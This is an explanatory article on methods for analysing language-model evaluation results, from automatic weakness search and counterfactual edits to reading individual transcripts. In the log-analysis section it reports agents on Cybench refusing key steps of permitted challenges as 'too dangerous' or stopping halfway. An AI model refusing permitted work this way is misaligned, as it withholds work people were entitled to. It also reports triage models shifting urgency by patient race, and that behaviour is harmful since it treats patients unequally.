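To check that such weaknesses were real, the researchers split each benchmark at random, searched one part and tested on the other. A language model decided which of the new questions fitted each reported weakness. They compared EvalTree with two other methods:

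- TextDiff shows a language model samples of failed and successful items and asks what might explain the failures.
- QualEval sorts all the items into a single list of categories and reports those with the lowest scores.

The test covered two 8-billion-parameter models on MATH and a comparison of two smaller models on 10,000 real chatbot requests. Performance on the new items was consistently lowest for the weaknesses that EvalTree reported, even though TextDiff had the unfair advantage of being able to check its candidates in advance with the same procedure that the researchers used to score the results.

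Testing whether a method finds all of a real model's weaknesses is much harder, because nobody knows the full list. Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of imaginary models with ten planted weaknesses, and EvalTree usually recovered these more accurately than the other two methods. They also used the reported weaknesses to choose training data. Synthetic questions aimed at a model's weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH by 2.5 times as much as the same number of questions aimed at a general description of the benchmark's skills.

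A search can also reveal problems with the metric. On Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena, EvalTree found a subgroup of requests about ethical and sensitive communication where GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to those that refused. GPT-4's low ranking there reflected voters' preferences more than its ability to communicate.

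### BehaviorBox: finding where two models differ

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They used about 80 million words from web pages, books, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. They represented each word by a 768-number embedding that reflects its context, followed by the probability that each of the two models gave to that word. They scaled up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the total magnitude, because the embedding would otherwise outweigh them.

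BehaviorBox then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each word's numbers from a few reusable patterns. It had 3,000 patterns in total and used about 50 per word. For each pattern, the researchers collected up to 50 words that matched it most strongly. They kept the group only if one model gave its words clearly higher probabilities than the other. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the groups and discarded incoherent ones, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand.

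The comparisons covered Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, before and after training for chat. The baseline was perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The basic 7-billion-parameter models had almost the same perplexity, 9.86 for Llama and 9.80 for OLMo. Yet comparisons between the two families found more distinct differences than any other comparison. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, for example, and OLMo at commas. Llama's chat version had much worse perplexity (13.91) than the basic version, but was better in 17 of the 26 groups where the two differed.

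Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether some of these differences appeared in text the models wrote themselves. They had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write freely, kept 500 texts from each, and counted eight strings, four that Llama had predicted better and four that OLMo had. Six of the eight appeared significantly more often in the writing of the model that had predicted them better. One of the other two, "morrow" (as in "to-morrow"), didn't appear at all. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times in Llama's writing and never in OLMo's.

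This is encouraging, but it tests a claim related to the original one. A model could be better at predicting tabs without writing more of them. The researchers also didn't measure the prediction gaps again on new text or compare BehaviorBox with other search methods. They describe BehaviorBox as a tool for generating hypotheses, which seems about right.

### Letting the scores choose the groups

EvalTree's branches group skills that seem similar, so they may not match where a model's performance changes. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by using the scores to decide how to divide the questions. At each step, a language model reads the questions and correct answers, but not the evaluated models' outputs, and proposes several ways to divide them, such as by topic or by number of reasoning steps. The language model then sorts every question under each proposal, and TIDE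 picks the division that best explains the scores.

For a single model, the best division is the one that most reduces the variance of the scores within groups. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dividing the questions into equal halves with accuracies of 90% and 50% gives variances of 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, a reduction of 0.04. If accuracy is 70% in both halves, the reduction is zero. With several models, TIDE also favours divisions that separate the models' scores more. In both cases it penalises divisions that leave one group very small.

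Chen and colleagues sampled 3,000 questions from each benchmark, built trees on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its overall accuracy on the weak groups that the two methods found. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, EvalTree | MMLU-Pro, TIDE | BBH, EvalTree | BBH, TIDE |
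| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 12.0 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 24.4 |

TIDE has a clear advantage over EvalTree on BBH. On MMLU-Pro the two methods are close for most models, but EvalTree found a far deeper weakness in DeepSeek-V3.2 than TIDE did.

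The researchers also used a rank correlation to measure whether the weak groups kept the same order of severity on the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, TIDE's correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Chen and colleagues call EvalTree's consistency there "near-zero", but their own figures range from 0.10 to 0.80. TIDE's consistency doesn't seem to come from using the scores to choose divisions. When the researchers chose among the proposed divisions at random, the correlation was 0.93, against 0.94 for the full method, but the depth of the weaknesses fell from 13.6 points to 1.5.

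The most striking gaps need caution because they may come from small groups. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart on MMLU-Pro overall, but 19 points apart on reasoning about anatomical structures, at 61.9% and 81.0%. Those percentages match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21, so the gap may be a difference of only four questions.

A more basic limitation is that one question can test several skills. EvalTree can show that a model struggles with a kind of legal question, but not which part of the answer it got wrong. *CRAFT* (2026) instead pairs each prompt with one criterion from the rubric for grading the answer, then clusters these pairs. The same legal question might appear once under citing the right statute and again under applying an exception to it.

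### When a search picks out only the failures

A search that favours high error can return a misleading part of a category that the model handles well. Suppose a customer-service model answers 80% of all questions correctly, including 170 of the 200 questions about refunds, or 85%. A search algorithm returns a group of 25 refund questions, of which the model got only 5 right, or 20%. The group is coherent, since every question in it is about refunds, and anyone who reads it will probably conclude that the model is bad at refunds. The model is actually slightly better at refunds than at everything else, because it got 94% of the other 175 refund questions right, and the algorithm left those out.

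Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, suspect that existing tools do this because they are meant to return groups with many errors. Their user study, described in a later section, tested Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot. It found that coherent groups often led people to describe a model's weaknesses incorrectly.

The usual way of scoring these tools does little to discourage the problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues count a weak slice as found if enough of the items a method returns belong to it. The method doesn't have to return most of the slice, and their main measure uses only ten items. That is reasonable in their tests because they already know the whole slice is weak, but the user of a real model is still trying to find that out.

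Some methods are much more exposed to this problem than others. Domino is vulnerable because the model's predictions help decide which items belong to a group. BehaviorBox is too, because it builds the two models' probabilities into its patterns and keeps only the strongest examples of each. Slice Finder avoids the problem because it always takes every item with a given feature value. EvalTree and TIDE sort questions by content, without using whether the model answered them correctly, so they cannot leave out the successes. They can still report a group that did badly by luck, which is a separate problem.

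Defenders of automatic search reply that its output is only a hypothesis, which someone still has to put into words and test. The test should cover all the items that fit the description, including those the model got right. In the refund example, this would add back the 175 missing questions, and the apparent weakness would disappear.

For images, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched a written description, then checked the top ones by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same kind of object, and accepted the description only if the gap exceeded 20 percentage points. For text, Yang and colleagues' labelling tool, SemSlicer, can collect the items that match a description. People can also check groups while the search is running. In *Active Slice Discovery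 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an annotator confirms whether selected errors belong to the same slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to choose which errors to show next. On several known slices of a dataset of toxic comments, the best versions reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice membership labels.

A description that fails the check may still cover a real weak subgroup. The 25 refund questions might all involve gift cards, which would mean "refunds" was too broad. The next step would be to collect every question about gift-card refunds and test the model on them.

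Ideally, the test should also use new items, as in any confirmatory analysis. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables. In the half of the data used for the search, the model's error rate was 67 percentage points higher on questions with a long chain of lookups than on the others. On held-out data, the gap was 48 points, so the weakness was real but smaller than it first appeared.

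They also tried 150 questions from one public benchmark and 115 from another. An existing search tool, SliceLine, found groups with high error rates in both, but none of the properties they tested passed their checks. The model may still have had weak subgroups, because in simulations with samples of these sizes, the procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A gap had to be about 36 points on one benchmark and 46 on the other to have an 80% chance of being confirmed, so retesting needs much more data than most searches set aside for it.

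Even a confirmed result can be hard to interpret. In the table-lookup test, six properties passed every check, but five of them involved long chains of lookups, either alone or combined with something else, such as an indirectly worded question. Repantis and colleagues think these five reflect a single pattern. They could recognise it because they had designed the questions and made the long chains difficult on purpose.

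## The case for changing one factor at a time

A breakdown compares different items, so a confounder, such as task length in OpenAI's figures, can create a gap. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with reward models, which score how good a response is. If the negative responses in a test set happen to contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will still give the negative responses lower scores. More data of the same kind won't help, because its negative responses will also contain more typos.

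Splitting the items by typos as well would fix this, but only if somebody has thought of typos. Supporters of controlled comparison prefer to take one response, write a positive and a negative version of it, and score both. The two versions share the same topic, typos and everything else that nobody thought to record. If the edit changes only the sentiment, any difference in score must come from sentiment or chance.

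### Measuring a paired effect

Suppose item i scores y_i(0) in one version and y_i(1) in the other. The difference within the item is d_i = y_i(1) − y_i(0), and the average effect over n items is

average effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) / n

If every answer is right or wrong, each difference is −1, 0 or 1. For example, a model might answer 200 questions twice, once in formal English and once in slang.

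| | Right in slang | Wrong in slang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in formal English | 130 | 20 |
| Wrong in formal English | 8 | 42 |

The model answers 75% of the 200 questions correctly in formal English and 69% in slang. On 172 questions the result is the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the other 28. The model gets 20 of those right only in formal English and 8 only in slang, so the effect of slang is (8 − 20) / 200, or −6 percentage points.

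McNemar's test uses only those 28 questions. If slang made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 4% of the time. With two separate sets of 200 questions, the same six-point gap would be much weaker evidence, because its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be 4.5 points instead of 2.6.

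Pairing also helps when two models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models with about 50% accuracy, it is 11 points without pairing and with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers it to 8 points, and averaging over many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

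### Answers that change on their own

Language models often give different answers to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases without changing anything. Its yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero removed the differences in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own machine. A model hosted by an outside company still sometimes gave different decisions across runs.

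Many studies report a flip rate, the share of items whose result changes after an edit. A flip rate means little without this baseline, and it can miss a real effect even with it. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a "yes" before and after the edit, then

expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

Suppose an edit raises the chance of admission from 50% to 60%. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50%, which is how often two runs of the original would disagree. The flip rate therefore looks like noise, even though the edit adds one admission for every ten patients. The direction of the flips shows the effect, because 30% of the pairs change towards admission and only 20% away from it.

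Evaluators need only one run of each version to test the average direction of the effect over many items, but they need several runs to say anything about a single item.

### Making the second version

The simplest edit swaps one word. A program can also edit text by following fixed rules. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses word lists to exchange "mother" with "father" and "black" with "white". Its rules change "her" to "him" or "his" depending on the neighbouring words, and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it doesn't change names or subtler cues, and it changes the words for everyone mentioned in the text. Errudite, an error-analysis tool covered in the next section, lets people write rules for editing text to test a suspicion about a model's mistakes.

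A language model can edit properties that have no fixed vocabulary, such as tone, but its edits need checking. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs the editing model to change only the target property and leave everything else as it is, even awkward phrasing. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, and if one fails, Claude Opus tries once to correct it. Automatic checks then test for problems such as a large change in length.

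Rewrites can have side effects even when they follow the instructions. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever property they had asked it to change. They therefore have the language model rewrite each response twice, for example from positive to negative and then back to positive, and compare the two rewrites instead of using the original. Neither rewrite has typos, so the correction cancels out. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of sentiment.

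### Placebo versions

Another approach is to add a placebo, a version that has the unwanted side effect but not the change under study. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore be sensitivity to wording.

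They then reanalysed an earlier study of 100 medical texts, using paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the original edits. The original edits had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of 120 tests, none of which involved gender. Repeated runs of the unchanged text would not have been an adequate substitute for the paraphrases. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the variation between those runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

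The same approach did find a bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the odds a model gave to "professor" by about 40%. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the odds usually favored one profession too heavily for a shift of that size to change the answer.

Choosing the placebo is difficult. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the placebo's effect too large and can hide a real effect. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) instead substitutes random words of equal length in the same part of the text, with 20 versions per case. These substitutions match the real edit in size and position, but they may produce nonsense, which the real edit doesn't.

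### Useful advice or just a longer prompt?

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) used a placebo to study Skills, which are files of reusable instructions that people add to a coding agent's prompt. A Skill might explain a web framework's conventions. Adding one gives the agent new advice but also makes the prompt longer.

The researchers collected 31 public Skills and 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. They judged that 117 Skill-project pairs matched directly. Four models then worked on the projects with no Skill, with the matching Skill, and with an irrelevant Skill whose length was within 5% of the matching one. Each model ran three times in each condition, and its score was the share of tasks it solved within two attempts.

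The total effect of the matching Skill is the sum of two differences:

matching − none = (irrelevant − none) + (matching − irrelevant)

Yang and Fan call the first bracket the length effect and the second the content effect. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
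| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The matching Skills lowered the average score of all four models, although the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1 just includes zero. Only the comparison with a placebo, an equally long but irrelevant Skill, suggests that the causes differ. The placebo alone produced most or all of the drop for Sonnet and Qwen, so shorter Skills might help them. Length hardly affected GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, which suggests that the advice itself lowered their scores.

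The evidence about the advice is weaker. The content effects for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are 1.1 and 1.4 points, smaller than the 4.4 points by which Sonnet's average score without any Skill varied across its three runs. An irrelevant Skill also doesn't test length alone, because its advice about another framework might confuse the agent. A later section covers experiments that pad inputs with neutral text.

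Yang and Fan also took five pairs in which the Skill had helped and removed its rules about what not to do. The models passed 111 tasks only with those rules and 74 only without them, a significant difference by McNemar's test (p = 0.008). But the test treats these 185 results as independent, and the tasks in a project build on one another. Averaging the results by model and project gives a benefit of 3.1 points with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 9.8, so the benefit looks much less certain.

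### One word in an emergency case

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) turned the records of 120 real emergency department visits into short case descriptions, then made versions that differed only in the one word stating the patient's race. For example, "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Both versions have an extra word, so comparing them should largely cancel out the effect of adding one.

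Five open-weight models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Five copies of the same model first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the other copies' answers. A final call to the model produced the team's decision. The researchers tested each model with four arrangements of which copies could see which answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

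In the separate answers, swapping Black and White changed the urgency level 6.2% to 10.6% of the time, depending on the model. Those rates alone prove little, because some answers would have changed without the swap. The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence. When Llama's answers differed, the Black version got the more urgent level 99 times and the White version 11 times. For Qwen3, the counts were 80 and 25. These counts overstate the independent evidence because they include repeated answers to the same cases, but all five models gave the Black version the more urgent level more often.

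The teams also gave the Black versions more urgent care on average in all 20 combinations, by between 0.019 and 0.069 levels. Of the 60 individual runs, 57 showed a gap in this direction and three showed no gap. When every copy of Qwen3 could see all the others' answers, the Black version got the more urgent level in 23 of 360 pairs and the White version in 6. The average effect is (23 − 6) / 360 = 0.047 levels, or a net change of one level for about one patient in 21.

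A breakdown of accuracy would have missed this, because each model's average error against the hospital's own urgency levels differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers in a separate run, and none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

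Telling the final step to ignore demographics, or hiding the patient's race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the copies' earlier answers already reflected the disparity. Telling every copy to correct for its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

The researchers' preferred fix gives each copy a different version of the same patient. When every copy could see all the others, this cut the gap between the copy shown a Black patient and the copy shown a White patient by 67% to 94%. But the team's decision can't depend on the patient's actual race, since every patient goes through the same set of versions. Removing race from all the inputs is a simpler way to achieve this, and it left accuracy about the same.

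### Effects that cancel out

Like an overall score, an average effect is a weighted average over subgroups, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, found this with models that predict what a speaker will do next in a conversation, such as ask a question or make an offer. The prompts often include a few labelled examples. If one of these comes from the conversation being tested, it can reveal the label of the previous turn. Copying that label gives the right answer when the speaker continues with the same kind of act and the wrong answer when the speaker switches.

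The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter models twice on the same questions, choosing the examples once from a pool that included the test conversation and once from a pool that did not. On recorded meetings, including the conversation multiplied the probability that Qwen2.5 gave to the correct label by about 13 (a geometric average) on continuations, where the label stays the same as the previous one. It cut that probability by about 40% on switches, where the label changes. In the first of two samples, Qwen2.5 wrongly repeated the previous label on 34% of switches, up from 10% without the conversation. Its overall accuracy still rose by 3.6 points.

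The other main dataset consisted of conversations between users and an automated assistant. Only 13.5% of its turns were continuations, so accuracy on continuations had to rise by 6.4 points to offset each point lost on switches. Mistral's overall accuracy fell by 3.8 points and Qwen's by 1.1, though Qwen's drop could be due to chance.

For a simpler text classifier, adding the previous turn's example to the training data helped on continuations and hurt on switches. A placebo test instead added an earlier example from the same conversation, with no overlapping text. This had no detectable effect on continuations, which supports the copying explanation.

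Amini and colleagues created these leaks on purpose, and both language models did worse on the meetings than a rule that always repeats the previous label. Stronger models may copy much less. Even so, a controlled comparison averaged over all items would have shown a modest improvement on meetings and hidden the harm on switches. Scoring continuations and switches separately would have revealed a difference, but without the controlled comparison, evaluators could not have tied it to the leaked label. Evaluators can combine the two methods by running each item in two versions and averaging the paired differences within each subgroup.

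### Where edits fall short

Edited text can be unnatural. People rarely describe someone as "White" in ordinary English. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) argues that test sentences which do so are therefore unlike a model's training data and can produce misleading gaps. This may affect the triage results, where Hispanic and Asian versions also received more urgent care than White versions, in 19 and 18 of the 20 combinations respectively. The models may be treating all three minority groups as more urgent, or the unusual word "White" may be making cases seem less urgent. Comparing each version with the one that gives no race would help distinguish these explanations.

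An edit can also change several things at once. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), another study of emergency triage, swapped both the patient's gender and first name, then ran extra versions to separate their effects. Such checks can't remove the problem entirely, because every property has to be worded somehow. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue that "the effect of gender" therefore has no single value. Evaluators can try several wordings and check whether the effect stays about the same.

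Some properties can't be edited. Nobody can turn a patient with ovarian cancer into a man without changing the rest of the case. OpenAI also couldn't turn a task about monitoring a training run into one about serving code, so it would have to compare different tasks and try to account for their other differences.

Even an effect isolated by changing one factor may not hold for real items. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how strongly language models' internal representations separate demographic groups. The separation fell by roughly half when the researchers replaced template sentences with more natural paraphrases. The study did not measure task scores, but effects on scores could shrink in the same way.

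Testing with edits can also underestimate a problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real medical records reveal a patient's background through names, postcodes and writing style, and these might change a model's output even when an explicit label doesn't. Groups of real patients also differ in ways that a word swap leaves out. If one group's records are more often incomplete, a model could give the same answer to identical cases from every group and still make more mistakes on that group. Finding that gap requires breaking down the results on real cases by group.

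## The case for reading individual outputs, and how a few can mislead

Breakdowns, automatic searches and controlled comparisons all rely on scores, so any scoring mistakes carry over into their results. If an answer key is wrong, a model can look weak on a subgroup because it answered the questions correctly. People who favour reading outputs therefore think evaluators should check individual cases before trusting any pattern in the scores.

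*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, which experts supplied along with their solutions. The strongest agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers examined those answers and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer was right in every case where the experts corrected their solution, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

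A breakdown of the uncorrected scores could have been badly misleading. The problems cover 11 areas of physics, with two to seven problems in each, so one wrong solution could lower an agent's score for an area by 14 to 50 percentage points.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale. Physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks and sorted the apparent errors by cause. If the question was flawed or its answer key was wrong, they called the case a benchmark error. Otherwise, it was a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer, and a model error if the answer was wrong.

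| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, counted as mistakes by the model.

The grader errors are easy to spot when someone reads the answers. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball resting on top. The answer key gives √6P/18, where P is the weight of each ball, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the grader compares how they are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

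The clearest evidence that mistakes in benchmark questions matter comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on condensed matter theory. Physicists reviewed every question, whether or not a model had failed it. They repaired 29, for example by stating a missing convention, and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy then rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader.

The rise on HLE-Physics, from 47% to 79%, is harder to interpret. For that benchmark, the physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and they dropped 86 of the 202. The model's average went from about 96 correct answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the whole increase comes from the smaller total.

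Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but dropping only the ones a model failed favours that model. Suppose 20 questions are ambiguous and the model happens to guess the intended meaning of ten. Reviewers who read only the failures will drop the ten it got wrong and keep the ten it got right, although all 20 are equally flawed.

The table may also understate the model's mistakes. The physicists checked each question first, and if it was flawed, they recorded a benchmark error and did not have to decide whether the model's answer was also wrong. But these problems don't change the main finding, because the CMT-Benchmark review did not depend on which questions the model had failed.

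### Failures that nobody had listed

Reading can also reveal problems that no evaluator had thought to measure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators look at the data by hand early on, and warns that they may be tempted to rush or skip this step.

The main example is an evaluation of agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. The scores were lower than the researchers expected, so they read some of the transcripts, which are full records of an agent's messages and actions. In several low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scores therefore partly measured whether the agent was willing to do the task.

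A later search of all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. An evaluator who had started with the keyword search could easily have concluded that refusals were rare.

Reading outputs can also show that a good score is undeserved. The official code for *TAU-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, included an agent that receives a few worked examples. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an automated review of transcripts revealed that those examples came from the benchmark itself. The researchers had already evaluated the agent by then, and they removed the agent from their analysis.

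Reading individual outputs can explain a gap in scores that would otherwise be easy to misinterpret. In Chandra and colleagues' test, an agent running the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it. The difference came largely from a set of linked problems about electronic structure, where the agent with web access made an early sign error that carried over into later problems and so counted as several failures. Someone who saw only the scores might suspect instead that search results distract the model.

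Correct answers are worth reading too. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest exceeded 95% accuracy. But models sometimes reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. An evaluator who scores only final answers or reads only the failures will miss this.

A single output can prove that a failure is possible or that an answer key is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of how often or why something happens.

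### How many outputs to read

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs has some flaw, and someone reads n outputs chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the flaw is

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a few values.

| Outputs read | 1% are flawed | 5% are flawed | 10% are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 75 | 47% | 2% | under 0.1% |

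If a tenth of the outputs are flawed, someone who reads five will see nothing wrong 59% of the time. Twenty clean outputs are better evidence, but they still can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A model that fails on about 14% of its outputs, or one in seven, has a 5% chance of producing 20 clean ones.

The formula holds only if readers notice every flaw in the outputs they read. If they notice only a share s of the flaws, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − ps)ⁿ. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, use this kind of calculation to plan reviews. Readers who catch every flaw would need to read 59 transcripts and find none to rule out a flaw rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of flaws, so they would need about 75 transcripts. An AI reviewer that catches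 only half would need about 120.

These numbers apply to one model on one benchmark, and they depend on the transcripts being independent. Someone who read 75 attempts at the same three tasks would learn very little about the other tasks.

Even 75 transcripts can be too many for people to read. Mohl and colleagues note that agent evaluations can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. They therefore built AI scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of flaw, such as broken tools or answers that the agent could look up. The scanners found flaws in five widely used benchmarks, and human reviewers verified these flaws. Some were difficult or impossible for the reviewers to find without help. But the scanners also missed some flaws, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks, so a scan that finds no flaws is only moderate evidence that a benchmark is sound.

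Finding a failure also doesn't show how often failures occur. If two of 20 random outputs are flawed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 32%.

Vivid examples make this worse, because people remember them but forget how many ordinary outputs they came from. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which asked for a differential equation whose solution would match a given curve. No agent solved it, and the intended solution uses some of the question's terms in an unusual sense. Someone who saw only that output might conclude that Astra was poor at differential equations, although it had solved 49 research-level physics problems.

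### Reading only the failures

Many error analyses leave out the model's successes. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that analysed samples of a model's errors. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, averaging 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of all the model's errors.

A larger sample of errors would not fix the main problem. Reading errors tells an evaluator how common a property is among failures, but the evaluator usually wants to know how often the model fails when the property is present. The two are related by

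error rate with the property = share of errors with the property × overall error rate / share of all items with the property

Suppose a model gets 20% of items wrong, and 60% of its errors involve long inputs. If 60% of all items are long, the error rate on long inputs is 0.6 × 20% / 0.6 = 20%, the same as on everything else. If only 30% are long, the error rate on them is 40%. The errors look the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to look at the items the model got right to tell whether it does worse on long inputs.

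The same caution applies to the patterns Ansari and colleagues found in 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still usually failed after the corrections. In one recurring pattern, the model answered a related question instead of the one it was asked. For example, all four attempts at one question found the correct values 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead of the values themselves. In another pattern, the model used a valid result in a setting where it didn't apply. These patterns are useful leads, and hardly anyone would have listed them as subgroups in advance, but reading the failures doesn't show how often the model avoids the same mistakes.

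### The distractor example

Wu and colleagues describe a case in which looking at a model's successes changed the conclusion. They studied BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. BiDAF was asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. It picked John Debney, although according to the passage Murray Gold arranged the 2005 version and Debney an earlier one.

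The model seems to have correctly narrowed the answer to a person, but it chose the wrong one, which Wu and colleagues call a distractor. In their user study, four of the ten participants independently suspected that BiDAF had this kind of weakness with numbers.

Wu and colleagues built Errudite, a tool that lets people write exact rules for selecting items. They used it to find every error in which BiDAF chose the wrong entity of the right type, such as the wrong person, date or number. There were 192, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors. Someone who read them all would probably be convinced that BiDAF is prone to this mistake.

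They then counted the successes as well.

| Questions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| The correct answer is an entity and the passage contains a distractor | 79% |

BiDAF did almost as well on entity questions with distractors as on entity questions in general. The participants who had believed in the weakness dropped or revised the idea after making similar comparisons.

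The one-point gap probably understates the effect of distractors a little, because the 80% includes the questions that have them. If four fifths of the entity questions had a distractor, for example, accuracy on the rest would be about 84%, and the gap would be five points. Even so, BiDAF was more accurate on questions with distractors than on questions overall.

Wu and colleagues also report that BiDAF was 88% accurate when a distractor was present and its answer had the right type. This figure overstates the model's accuracy with distractors because the second condition depends on the model's answer. A correct answer always has the right type, so the condition removes only wrong answers. A later section covers this problem.

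Finally, they tested whether the distractors had caused the 192 errors. They replaced each wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#" and ran the model again. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 91 cases (48% by the paper's rounding) and a different wrong answer in 56 (29%). In the other 45 (23%), it picked the same place in the passage, which now contained the "#".

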